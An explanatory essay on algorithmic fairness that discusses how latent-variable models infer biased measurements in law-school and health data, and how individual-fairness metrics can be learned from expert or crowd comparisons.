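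Their data came from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It recorded each student's earlier college grades, LSAT score and first-year law grades, and the researchers believed that race and sex had biased all three. They therefore proposed a hidden variable, knowledge, which influences all three records alongside race and sex. For college grades, the equation is

college grades = constant + w₁ × knowledge + w₂ × race + w₃ × sex + noise.

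The model draws every student's knowledge from the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the student's race or sex. This assumes WAE with a gap of exactly zero. The model attributes any difference in average grades or scores between races to the direct effect of race on the records, so it can't show whether a difference in knowledge caused part of it.

A student's knowledge, in the ordinary sense, depends on schooling, which can differ by race. The variable is closer to what Hertweck and colleagues call potential. Its bias terms combine the effects of unequal schooling with the test's errors, and the model cannot separate the two.

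Kusner and colleagues compared four ways of predicting first-year grades. The error is the root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| What the prediction uses | Error |
|---|---|
| Grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Grades and LSAT only | 0.894 |
| The parts of grades and LSAT that race and sex don't predict | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Using inferred knowledge raised the error by about 6% compared with using everything. The increase is small, but the error measures how well the model predicts law school grades, which the researchers consider biased, and not how well it measures knowledge. They also tested the first two methods for counterfactual fairness and found that the predictions shifted when they changed a student's race. But they generated the altered students from their own model, so the test depends on that model being right.

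Kusner and colleagues write that assumptions of this kind are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and that people should treat such models as provisional. They also mention a way to make predictions approximately fair under several competing models at once, which would suit a college that can't choose between rows of the table.

Another assumption, which matters more for individuals, is that race shifts the grades of everyone of the same race by the same amount. Kusner and colleagues build this into their equation for college grades, yet they reject criteria that look only at average effects, because half of a group could suffer strong discrimination while the other half benefits from it. The equal shift is the even loss from the earlier example of Hal, Iris and Jo. If the loss were uneven, the model would overestimate Jo's knowledge and underestimate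 Iris's.

### Health from eight proxies

*Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) applies a latent-variable model to the health-care data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. It treats health as a hidden variable with eight proxies, instead of replacing cost with a better proxy. The eight are total cost, avoidable cost, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, cholesterol, and measures of diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

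They used half of the data to estimate how a patient's race and records from the previous year predicted health. They then predicted health for the other half as if every patient were Black, so two patients who differed only in race got the same score. For comparison, they built two scores that predicted cost, one without using race and one with race fixed in the same way. The table shows how many fewer chronic conditions white patients had than Black patients with the same score.

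| Score | Difference in chronic conditions |
|---|---|
| Predicted cost, race left out | 0.96 |
| Predicted cost, race fixed | 0.58 |
| Predicted health, race fixed | 0.05 |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. The overall result is a large improvement over predicting cost, but the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight proxies that defined health in the model. A score built partly to predict chronic conditions should predict them better than one built to predict cost. A stronger test would have used a measure of illness that was not among the proxies.

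The model behind the last row also assumed that none of the eight proxies was biased by race. Boeschoten and colleagues then allowed for bias in total cost, and found that white patients' care cost about 22% more than that of equally healthy Black patients. The paper's table of biases labels this figure as if *Black* patients' care cost more, but the direction given in the text matches what Obermeyer and colleagues found.

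Boeschoten and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the other proxies and found a statistically significant bias in all eight. Each estimate uses the proxies not under test as anchors, so the eight results can't all be accepted as they stand. A bias in cost alone could make the other seven look biased in the opposite direction. They report that the risk scores could be made fairer without allowing for these biases, but they judged fairness by the proxies, which would not have revealed a bias shared by all eight.

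Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, are more explicit about their anchor. They inferred the severity of heart failure in 2,942 New York patients from four measurements: the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, a hormone level, blood pressure and heart rate. Their model lets groups differ in how sick patients are at their first visit, how fast they get worse and how often they see a doctor. It requires each measurement to relate to severity in the same way in every group, and they point out that it could not be estimated otherwise.

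Chiang and colleagues estimate the true gap between groups by assuming that the measurements are unbiased. Kusner and colleagues instead estimate the measurement bias, assuming that there is no true gap. Chiang and colleagues found that Black patients started care at a more severe stage than white patients, equivalent to about three more years of the disease, and saw doctors 10% less often at the same severity. If the same heart reading corresponded to a different severity in Black patients, part of the estimated gap would be an error. But unbiased measurement is a more plausible assumption for heart readings than for test scores.

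### When the outcome itself is wrong

Many algorithms never estimate a construct. They learn to predict a recorded outcome, such as a reviewer's rating, and repeat its errors. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) works out how much of the error gets through when the rating equals the truth plus a bias that depends only on the applicant's sex. It measures the algorithm's bias by how much the score changes when someone alters an application to suggest a man instead of a woman. The biased ratings add

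(average rating error for men − average rating error for women) × change in the probability of being a man.

The probability here is conditional on the information given to the algorithm. Suppose reviewers overrate men by 0.05 and underrate women by 0.05, and the alteration raises the probability that the applicant is a man from 30% to 80%. The algorithm then adds 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05, to the man's score. If the algorithm's information did not help predict the applicant's sex, the biased ratings would add nothing. Some bias could remain even with perfect ratings, because details that suggest an applicant's sex may also help predict the true outcome.

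*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that biased outcomes did the most harm in the four data sets whose other features revealed group membership well. In two data sets where those features revealed little about group membership, one of them based on COMPAS, even the highest level of bias tested did not significantly change the paper's measure of fairness.

Demographic parity, which equalizes the rates of favourable decisions across groups, is a cruder remedy. In simulations of lending, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* found that it removed every disparity between groups when the bias shifted all of a group's outcomes by the same amount. According to the paper, this result does not hold for biased outcomes in general. Criteria that rely on the recorded outcome, such as equalized odds, failed whatever form the bias took.

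### Equal people, unequal estimates

Suppose the groups are truly equal, and a college knows this and has removed the average bias from every measurement. It can still treat equally ready applicants differently if it has better information about one group. Colleges often know the schools and letter writers of privileged applicants better, so they can interpret those applicants' files more accurately.

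Suppose readiness has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups, and each applicant has three measurements. The measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 in group 1 and about 0.17 in group 2. The best estimate lies three-quarters of the way from the mean to the applicant's average score in group 1, but only halfway in group 2. For two applicants with a readiness of 0.70, one in each group, the estimates will average 0.65 in group 1 and 0.60 in group 2.

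The college could avoid this by using the plain average of each applicant's three scores, without pulling it toward the mean. The table compares applicants' chances of admission under the two methods. The cutoffs, 0.62 for the best estimates and about 0.70 for the plain averages, admit the same total number of people from two groups of equal size.

| True readiness | Best estimate, group 1 | Best estimate, group 2 | Plain average, group 1 | Plain average, group 2 |
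|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15% | 8% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 76% | 34% | 53% | 52% |
| 0.80 | 99% | 73% | 96% | 85% |

With the best estimates, able applicants from group 2 are much less likely to be admitted than equally able applicants from group 1. With the plain averages, equally able applicants near the cutoff have almost the same chance in both groups, but group 2 has the advantage below the cutoff and group 1 has it well above. Overall, selection by best estimates admits 8.3% of group 1 and 4.5% of group 2, and selection by plain averages does the reverse. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* proves that a selective college using best estimates achieves neither equal admission rates nor equal chances for equally skilled students unless its information about both groups is equally precise. To make it so, the college could collect more measurements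 from group 2 or discard some of its information about group 1, but discarding information would make its selection worse.

If the groups truly differ in average severity, even the best estimates differ for equally sick patients from different groups. Chiang and colleagues prove that a model which ignores differences in severity at the first visit will underestimate the severity of the sicker group. Accurate estimates therefore have to use group membership, but using it moves each patient's estimate toward the average of their own group, so two equally sick patients from different groups get different estimates on average. If the measurements work equally well in both groups, a model that ignores group treats these two patients alike, but it underestimates the severity of the sicker group as a whole. A hospital has to choose between estimating each group's severity accurately and treating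 equally sick patients alike, even when nothing is wrong with its measurements.

Every estimate is also uncertain. In the admissions example, two applicants from group 1 with identical best estimates have about a 52% chance of being within 0.05 of each other in readiness. For two applicants from group 2, the chance is about 38%. A college that gives the same decision to people with the same estimate will often treat quite different people alike. It will also give different decisions to people who are alike, which individual fairness forbids. Jacobs and Wallach describe a teacher-scoring system that handles uncertainty by assuming every teacher is average until there is enough evidence otherwise. This protects teachers from being judged on a few unlucky results, but it makes an excellent teacher with few pupils look average.

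There may be no record that Iris took the test in a second language. Some latent-variable models are designed to infer unrecorded groups, such as second-language test takers, from patterns in the answers. Wallin and Huang describe this approach, and *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) shows that it also needs anchors or a substitute for them. If Iris lost more points to the language on long word problems than on bare equations, a model might detect this from her answers. But if the language lowered her score equally on every question, her answers would look like those of a less able applicant.

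## Who decides which people are similar?

A latent-variable model can estimate how ready Ana and Ben are for college, but it can't determine whether two applicants should count as similar because they are equally ready. Some people think a college should also consider hardship, potential, or what an applicant would bring to other students. Someone has to decide what counts before anyone can measure the distance between applicants.

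### A contested construct

Jacobs and Wallach call the similarity of two people an essentially contested construct, one with several meanings that depend on context and can conflict. They criticize Dwork and colleagues for writing that a metric may reflect the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". In their view, this phrase hides how hard it is to state and test a metric's assumptions, including the assumption about which meaning of similarity to use.

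The phrase also leaves open how a society would reach agreement. If half of an admissions office compares applicants by readiness and the other half by potential, better measurement won't show who is right. Jacobs and Wallach want people to treat such a dispute as one about values and argue it in terms those affected can follow. They insist that whoever builds a metric state which meaning it uses, but not that everyone accept a single meaning.

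The choice matters a great deal because every decision rule is individually fair under some metric. To construct one, set the distance between two people equal to the distance between the decisions they receive:

d(x, y) = D(M(x), M(y)).

The Lipschitz condition, which requires that the decisions about two people differ no more than the people do, then holds automatically. Even a college that admitted only applicants named Adams would satisfy it. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement for some choices of features and metric. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues write in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025) that the definition in a way "outsources" the question of which decisions are fair to the search for a metric.

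### Is similar treatment enough?

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. In one example, a system advises a college to reject everyone, and applicants who would have done well there can rightly complain. In another, developers build a criminal risk score that satisfies individual fairness, then raise every defendant's score by the same large amount. The differences between scores stay the same, so the system still satisfies individual fairness, but every defendant now looks more dangerous for no reason.

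Ben-David and colleagues' view that fairness is always comparative suggests a reply. They imagine a rejected applicant who later graduates with distinction from a similar university. The first university may simply have made a mistake. The applicant's complaint of unfairness becomes more convincing if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades and test scores. On this view, rejecting everyone is wrong but not unfair.

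Fleisher considers a related reply, that the examples violate justice or some other value rather than fairness. Fleisher answers that a rejected candidate who called the treatment unfair would not seem to be misusing the word. This is partly a disagreement about terms. Either way, satisfying the condition doesn't show that a system treats people acceptably. In Dwork and colleagues' method, the decision maker also minimizes a loss, which would usually rule out rejecting everyone. But the decision maker chooses the loss, so a court that preferred to detain people could choose one that favours high scores.

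Fleisher also argues that the principle gives little guidance, because building the metric already requires judgements about what is fair. One university in the paper learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants. That preference predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. Another university adds points to black applicants' SAT scores, because the test may be biased and these applicants have had less access to preparation. Each university can write down a metric under which its rule is fair, so choosing between the rules requires a moral judgement about when race may count.

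Fleisher grants that a metric could still help collect such judgements and apply them consistently. People might agree about a few hundred pairs of applicants, and a metric could extend their judgements to everyone else. Most work on learning metrics only requires a metric to do this.

Another objection is that some tasks have no accurate metric. Bridget and Claire, two hypothetical applicants, have the same grades and SAT scores. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't choose between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. Fleisher infers that an accurate metric would have to do something impossible: place the two equally far from the ideal applicant both before and after the retake, while also placing Claire closer after it.

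This inference is hasty, because a metric measures how alike people are, while the committee is undecided about who is better. Put achievement and service on two axes, with the ideal applicant at (1, 1), Bridget at (0.5, 0.9) and Claire at (0.9, 0.5). If the retake moves Claire to (0.91, 0.5), she is slightly closer to the ideal than Bridget, but individual fairness doesn't oblige the committee to prefer her. The example does show that, to define a metric, someone has to decide how large a gap in service separates two applicants as much as a given gap in achievement, and reasonable people may refuse to name a figure.

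### Biased judges

Many attempts to find a metric rely on human judgement, and Fleisher warns that human judges have systematic biases, some of them unconscious. Averaging the answers of many judges doesn't remove a bias they share, just as averaging self-reported heights doesn't remove the exaggeration.

Fleisher's remedy is to use group criteria as well, since they can reveal bias that shows up only in the aggregate. This helps, but a gap in admission rates is evidence of a biased metric only if we assume something about how the groups really compare.

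Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that explicitly considered implicit bias, but Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, had proposed a check for it. A judge first says whether a sensitive feature, such as race, should affect a particular comparison. If the judge says no, other judges make the same comparison with that feature removed or changed, and a different judgment suggests bias. Ilvento doesn't consider this a complete solution, partly because it is probably impossible to remove every sign of race or gender from a file.

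Researchers can also try to correct for bias statistically. Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, includes work on ranking from pairwise comparisons that accounts for bias. But if every judge underrates Ben by the same amount, their answers look exactly like those unbiased judges would give if Ben were less able. A shift that affects every question on a test is undetectable for the same reason.

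### Questions for an arbiter

Ilvento imagines a human arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognize similarity without having to define it. The arbiter judges comparisons, such as whether Ana is more like Ben or more like Carla, and estimates distances, such as how far apart Ana and Ben are on a scale from 0 to 1. People find it hard to give consistent numbers, so Ilvento's method uses as few distance estimates as possible.

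The method relies on the fact that underestimating distances is safe. If a college treats people as closer together than they are, its decisions still satisfy the condition under the true distances. Choose one applicant, r, as a reference point. For any two others,

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If Ana is 0.5 from the reference applicant and Ben is 0.3 from the same person, Ana and Ben are at least 0.2 apart, and the college can use 0.2 as its estimate.

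The arbiter first sorts the applicants by their distance from the reference applicant, using only comparisons. For 1,000 applicants this takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons, although there are 499,500 pairs of applicants. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the first and last people on the sorted list. If these differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the procedure splits the list in half and repeats the step for each half. Otherwise everyone in that part of the list gets the same distance.

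The estimates can be far too low. If Ana and Ben are both 0.3 from the reference applicant, their estimated distance is zero, but the true distance could be as high as 0.6. Ilvento therefore uses several reference applicants and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

Ilvento's main results assume that there is one arbiter or that all arbiters agree. If they disagree, it matters how the college combines their distances. Suppose Kit went to Ana's school and scored 1250, the same as Ben. One arbiter discounts the effect of drilling and puts Ana and Ben at distance zero and Kit 0.3 from both. Another goes by scores and puts Ben and Kit at distance zero and Ana 0.3 from both. If the college uses the larger distance for each pair, it can give Ana a better chance than Ben, which the first arbiter considers unfair. If it uses the smaller distance, it has to treat Ana like Ben and Ben like Kit,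 so Ana and Kit get the same chance even though both arbiters put them 0.3 apart.

When arbiters disagree slightly about how similar two people are, Ilvento suggests using the smaller distance. When they disagree seriously, she suggests that they discuss it. Arbiters may disagree because they know different groups of applicants, because the data are wrong, or because society has no settled view. Ilvento expects arguments about specific pairs to be easier to resolve than arguments about hypothetical cases, but leaves open who should choose the arbiters and whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

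### Learning weights from comparisons

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, do without numerical questions and allow judges to make mistakes. They ask only whether person i is more like person j or person k. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the chance that a judge picks j is

P(j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d²(i, k) − d²(i, j))).

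The Rasch model of test questions uses the same curve. If j and k are equally far from i, the judge picks each half the time. If k's squared distance from i is larger than j's by 2, the judge picks j 88% of the time. So the model allows for random mistakes, mostly in close cases, but a bias that all the judges share becomes part of the metric.

The distance itself is a weighted distance over recorded features, known as a Mahalanobis distance:

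d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)].

Here x − y lists the differences between two people on each feature, and K is a table of weights. Olson and colleagues assume that K has low rank, which amounts to combining the features into a few summary numbers and taking the ordinary distance between them. For example, one summary number could be an applicant's test score divided by 500, minus 0.3 if their school drills its pupils. Ana and Ben would both get 2.5 and Kit would get 2.2, which reproduces the first arbiter's distances.

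The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of the weights. For each person i, it sets up a random walk among the other people that tends to move from those whom judges find close to i toward those they find distant. The share of time the walk spends on each person indicates how far that person is from i. The algorithm then uses eigenvectors to turn these distances into a first version of K, which is why the paper calls this step spectral.

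The second step is gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time to make the judges' answers more probable. It minimizes the average of

log(1 + e^−m),

where m is the squared distance from i to the person the judge rejected, minus the squared distance to the person the judge picked. From a bad starting point, gradient descent might settle on the wrong weights. Olson and colleagues prove that the first step gets close enough to avoid this when there are enough people. After T steps, the error in K is at most a constant times e^−T + 1/n, where n is the number of people. The proof assumes that judges answer a fixed share of all possible questions, so doubling the number of people requires about eight times as many answers.

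### What the experiments show

Each synthetic data set in the paper has 120 people with 20 features. That gives 120 × 119 × 118 = 1,685,040 ordered triples (i, j, k), and the experiments included each with a probability of one half, for a total of about 840,000 simulated answers. A human judge taking five seconds per answer would need nearly 1,200 hours.

Olson and colleagues then trained a neural network to be accurate and to be fair under the learned metric, and measured its fairness under both the learned and the true metric. For their preferred measure, they search for a person similar to each individual for whom the model does much worse, and average the ratio of the two losses. A value near 1 means that the search found little unfairness. They also report the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the distance between two decisions to the distance between the two people, since the Lipschitz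 condition limits this ratio. The table shows some of the results.

| Data | Average measure, learned metric | Average measure, true metric | Worst pair, learned metric | Worst pair, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, features with unequal spread | 1.007 | 1.003 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Synthetic, correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |
| Employment | 1.000 | 0.998 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
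| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Crime rates by community | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

On the average measure, the two metrics agree to within 1% on 13 of the 14 data sets and differ by 6.2% on the other, the data on community crime. But nearly all the values are close to 1, and Olson and colleagues report no comparison with a deliberately wrong metric, so it is unclear how much a bad metric would have changed the result.

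For the worst pair, the two metrics differ by 1% to 160%. With the correlated synthetic features, the model was only about half as fair to its worst-treated pair as the learned metric indicated. Olson and colleagues point out that this figure is unstable, because it is a maximum and a small error in a very short distance can change it greatly. That is a good reason not to judge an algorithm by this figure alone, but it still matters because individual fairness is meant to hold for every pair.

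The "true" metric in these experiments is a randomly drawn distance over recorded features, even where the data describe real people. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover such a metric from answers that follow the model, but even better agreement would not show that the metric matches the constructs. Any distance over recorded features puts two people with identical files at distance zero. If Iris's file doesn't record that she took the test in a second language, every such metric will place her with less able applicants who have the same file.

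### Knowledge beyond the file

Experts can narrow this gap if they know how the records came about. An admissions officer who knows which schools drill their pupils would say that Ana is more like Ben than like Kit. The learned weights can make the same correction for future applicants if the files identify the schools, but if the files contain only scores, no set of weights can place Ana close to Ben and far from Kit. The officer also has to be right about the drilling, which someone would have to check with outside evidence.

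Knowledge about a particular person is harder to apply to other people. Ilvento gives the example of a student who took a year away from school. An arbiter who asks why might learn that the student was ill or had been suspended, and would judge the two cases differently. But if the file shows only a missing year, the learned metric can't distinguish a later applicant who was ill from one who was suspended. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019), experts likewise judge only a small sample of people, and the system uses recorded attributes for everybody else.

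Ilvento connects the problem to Friedler and colleagues' framework by describing the arbiter as a translator between the construct space and the recorded features. The features may not be rich enough to reproduce the arbiter's judgements. Ilvento calls automation in sensitive settings "a privilege and not a right", and thinks people may need to stay involved in the decisions if arbiters agree with each other but a computer can't learn to match their judgements.

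### When only some pairs have labels

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* also asks experts an easier question, which people are equally deserving instead of how similar they are. It records the answers as links in a network. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, start from such a network with most of its links missing. A missing link may mean that two people are different or that nobody has compared them.

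The method alternates between training a model to classify people, with a penalty for representing linked people differently, and using the resulting representations to predict new links. It adds the most probable links and some random ones, because it would otherwise predict links only between people who already have some. In tests on six real-world networks, the method improved individual fairness and kept accuracy high.

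A wrong link makes the model treat two different people alike, which may reduce accuracy but doesn't violate individual fairness. A missing link is more serious because the model may then treat two similar people differently. Since the method predicts links from representations that depend on people's data, it may well miss pairs like Ana and Ben, whose records differ only because of a biased measurement.

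### Asking real people

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) used answers from 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each read about the same 200 defendants from the COMPAS data, rated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, and decided whether to grant bail. The researchers inferred similarity from the ratings instead of asking about it directly, so two defendants with the same rating counted as similar even if the juror had different reasons for each.

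The metrics learned from these ratings predicted new comparisons clearly better than an unweighted distance did. When Wang and colleagues applied one of the methods to COMPAS's own scores, they reported an improvement "by a large margin", but the metric's error rate on comparisons fell by at most five percentage points, for example from 35% to 30%. Results varied by about as much between repeated runs.

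The former jurors also earned ten cents for each bail decision that matched the record of whether the defendant reoffended within two years, and lost ten cents for each that didn't. This probably made them more careful, but it also rewarded them for predicting arrests. A metric learned from their answers may therefore share the flaws of arrest records. Even with this incentive, they disagreed widely about bail. Among defendants they rated likely to reoffend, one former juror granted bail to 96% and another to none.

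*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) had ten people in each community judge whether a risk assessment system should treat the two defendants in a pair similarly, for 500 pairs. A majority vote decided each pair, and ties counted as "not similar". The participants then looked at pairs that their community's standard treated as similar and judged whether a given difference in risk scores was acceptable. The first question corresponds roughly to the threshold in Friedler and colleagues' definition for who counts as similar, and the second to the threshold for how differently a system may treat similar people.

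The instructions defined two defendants as similar if giving them significantly different scores would be unfair. This supports Fleisher's point that a metric depends on earlier judgements about fairness. The instructions are still a sensible way to collect those judgements, but the resulting metric can't serve as independent evidence that the community's view is right. The majority vote also hides disagreement, because a pair gets no protection if only four of ten people think the two defendants are similar.

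A related proposal, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), uses people's reactions to decide whether race belongs in the metric. Online workers see pairs of defendants who received different predictions although a metric rates them as highly similar, and say whether the difference is fair. If the workers accept the difference more often when the metric includes race than when it omits race, the researchers conclude that the metric should ignore race. This test can show which metric fits the workers' sense of fairness, but the workers may share a prejudice.

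Researchers often rely on such workers because, as *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) notes, recruiting a large sample of experts is expensive and impractical. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), which also collected judgements about pairs of COMPAS defendants, warns against basing policy on its results because its participants were not people affected by COMPAS. It suggests that a study meant to inform policy could ask inmates.
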